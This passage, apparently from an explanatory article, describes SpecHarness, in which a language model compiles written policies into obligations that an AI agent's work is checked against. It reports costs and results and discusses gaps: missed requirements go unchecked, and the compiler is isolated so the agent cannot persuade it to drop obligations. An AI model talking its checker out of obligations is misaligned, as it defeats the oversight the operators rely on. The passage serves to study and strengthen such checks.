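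They also changed files 248 times after the software had checked them. A version that ignored such changes would have relied on an outdated result every time, while the full system never would have. The full system used 1.53 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, and took 1.24 times as long as an ordinary agent. It also did better than several rival methods, but Li and colleagues had themselves adapted those methods to the tests, and no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison.

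Lee and Lee's principle exposes a weakness in SpecHarness. A language model decides what the written rules require when it compiles the list of obligations, and no person approves the list before it takes effect. The chosen compiler, GPT-5.6 Sol, did well in a set of trial tasks, finding 77 of 81 requirements, but a requirement it misses never becomes an obligation, and the agent can finish without meeting it. The compiler works separately from the agent and cannot change the list during the task, so the agent can't persuade it to drop an obligation.

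The lamp company could fix this by having the finance manager read and adopt the compiled list. A refund policy might produce a dozen obligations, which the manager could compare with the original policy in a few minutes. The manager should look mainly for missing rules, such as the one about photographs, because the software will never report a failure to meet an obligation that isn't on the list.
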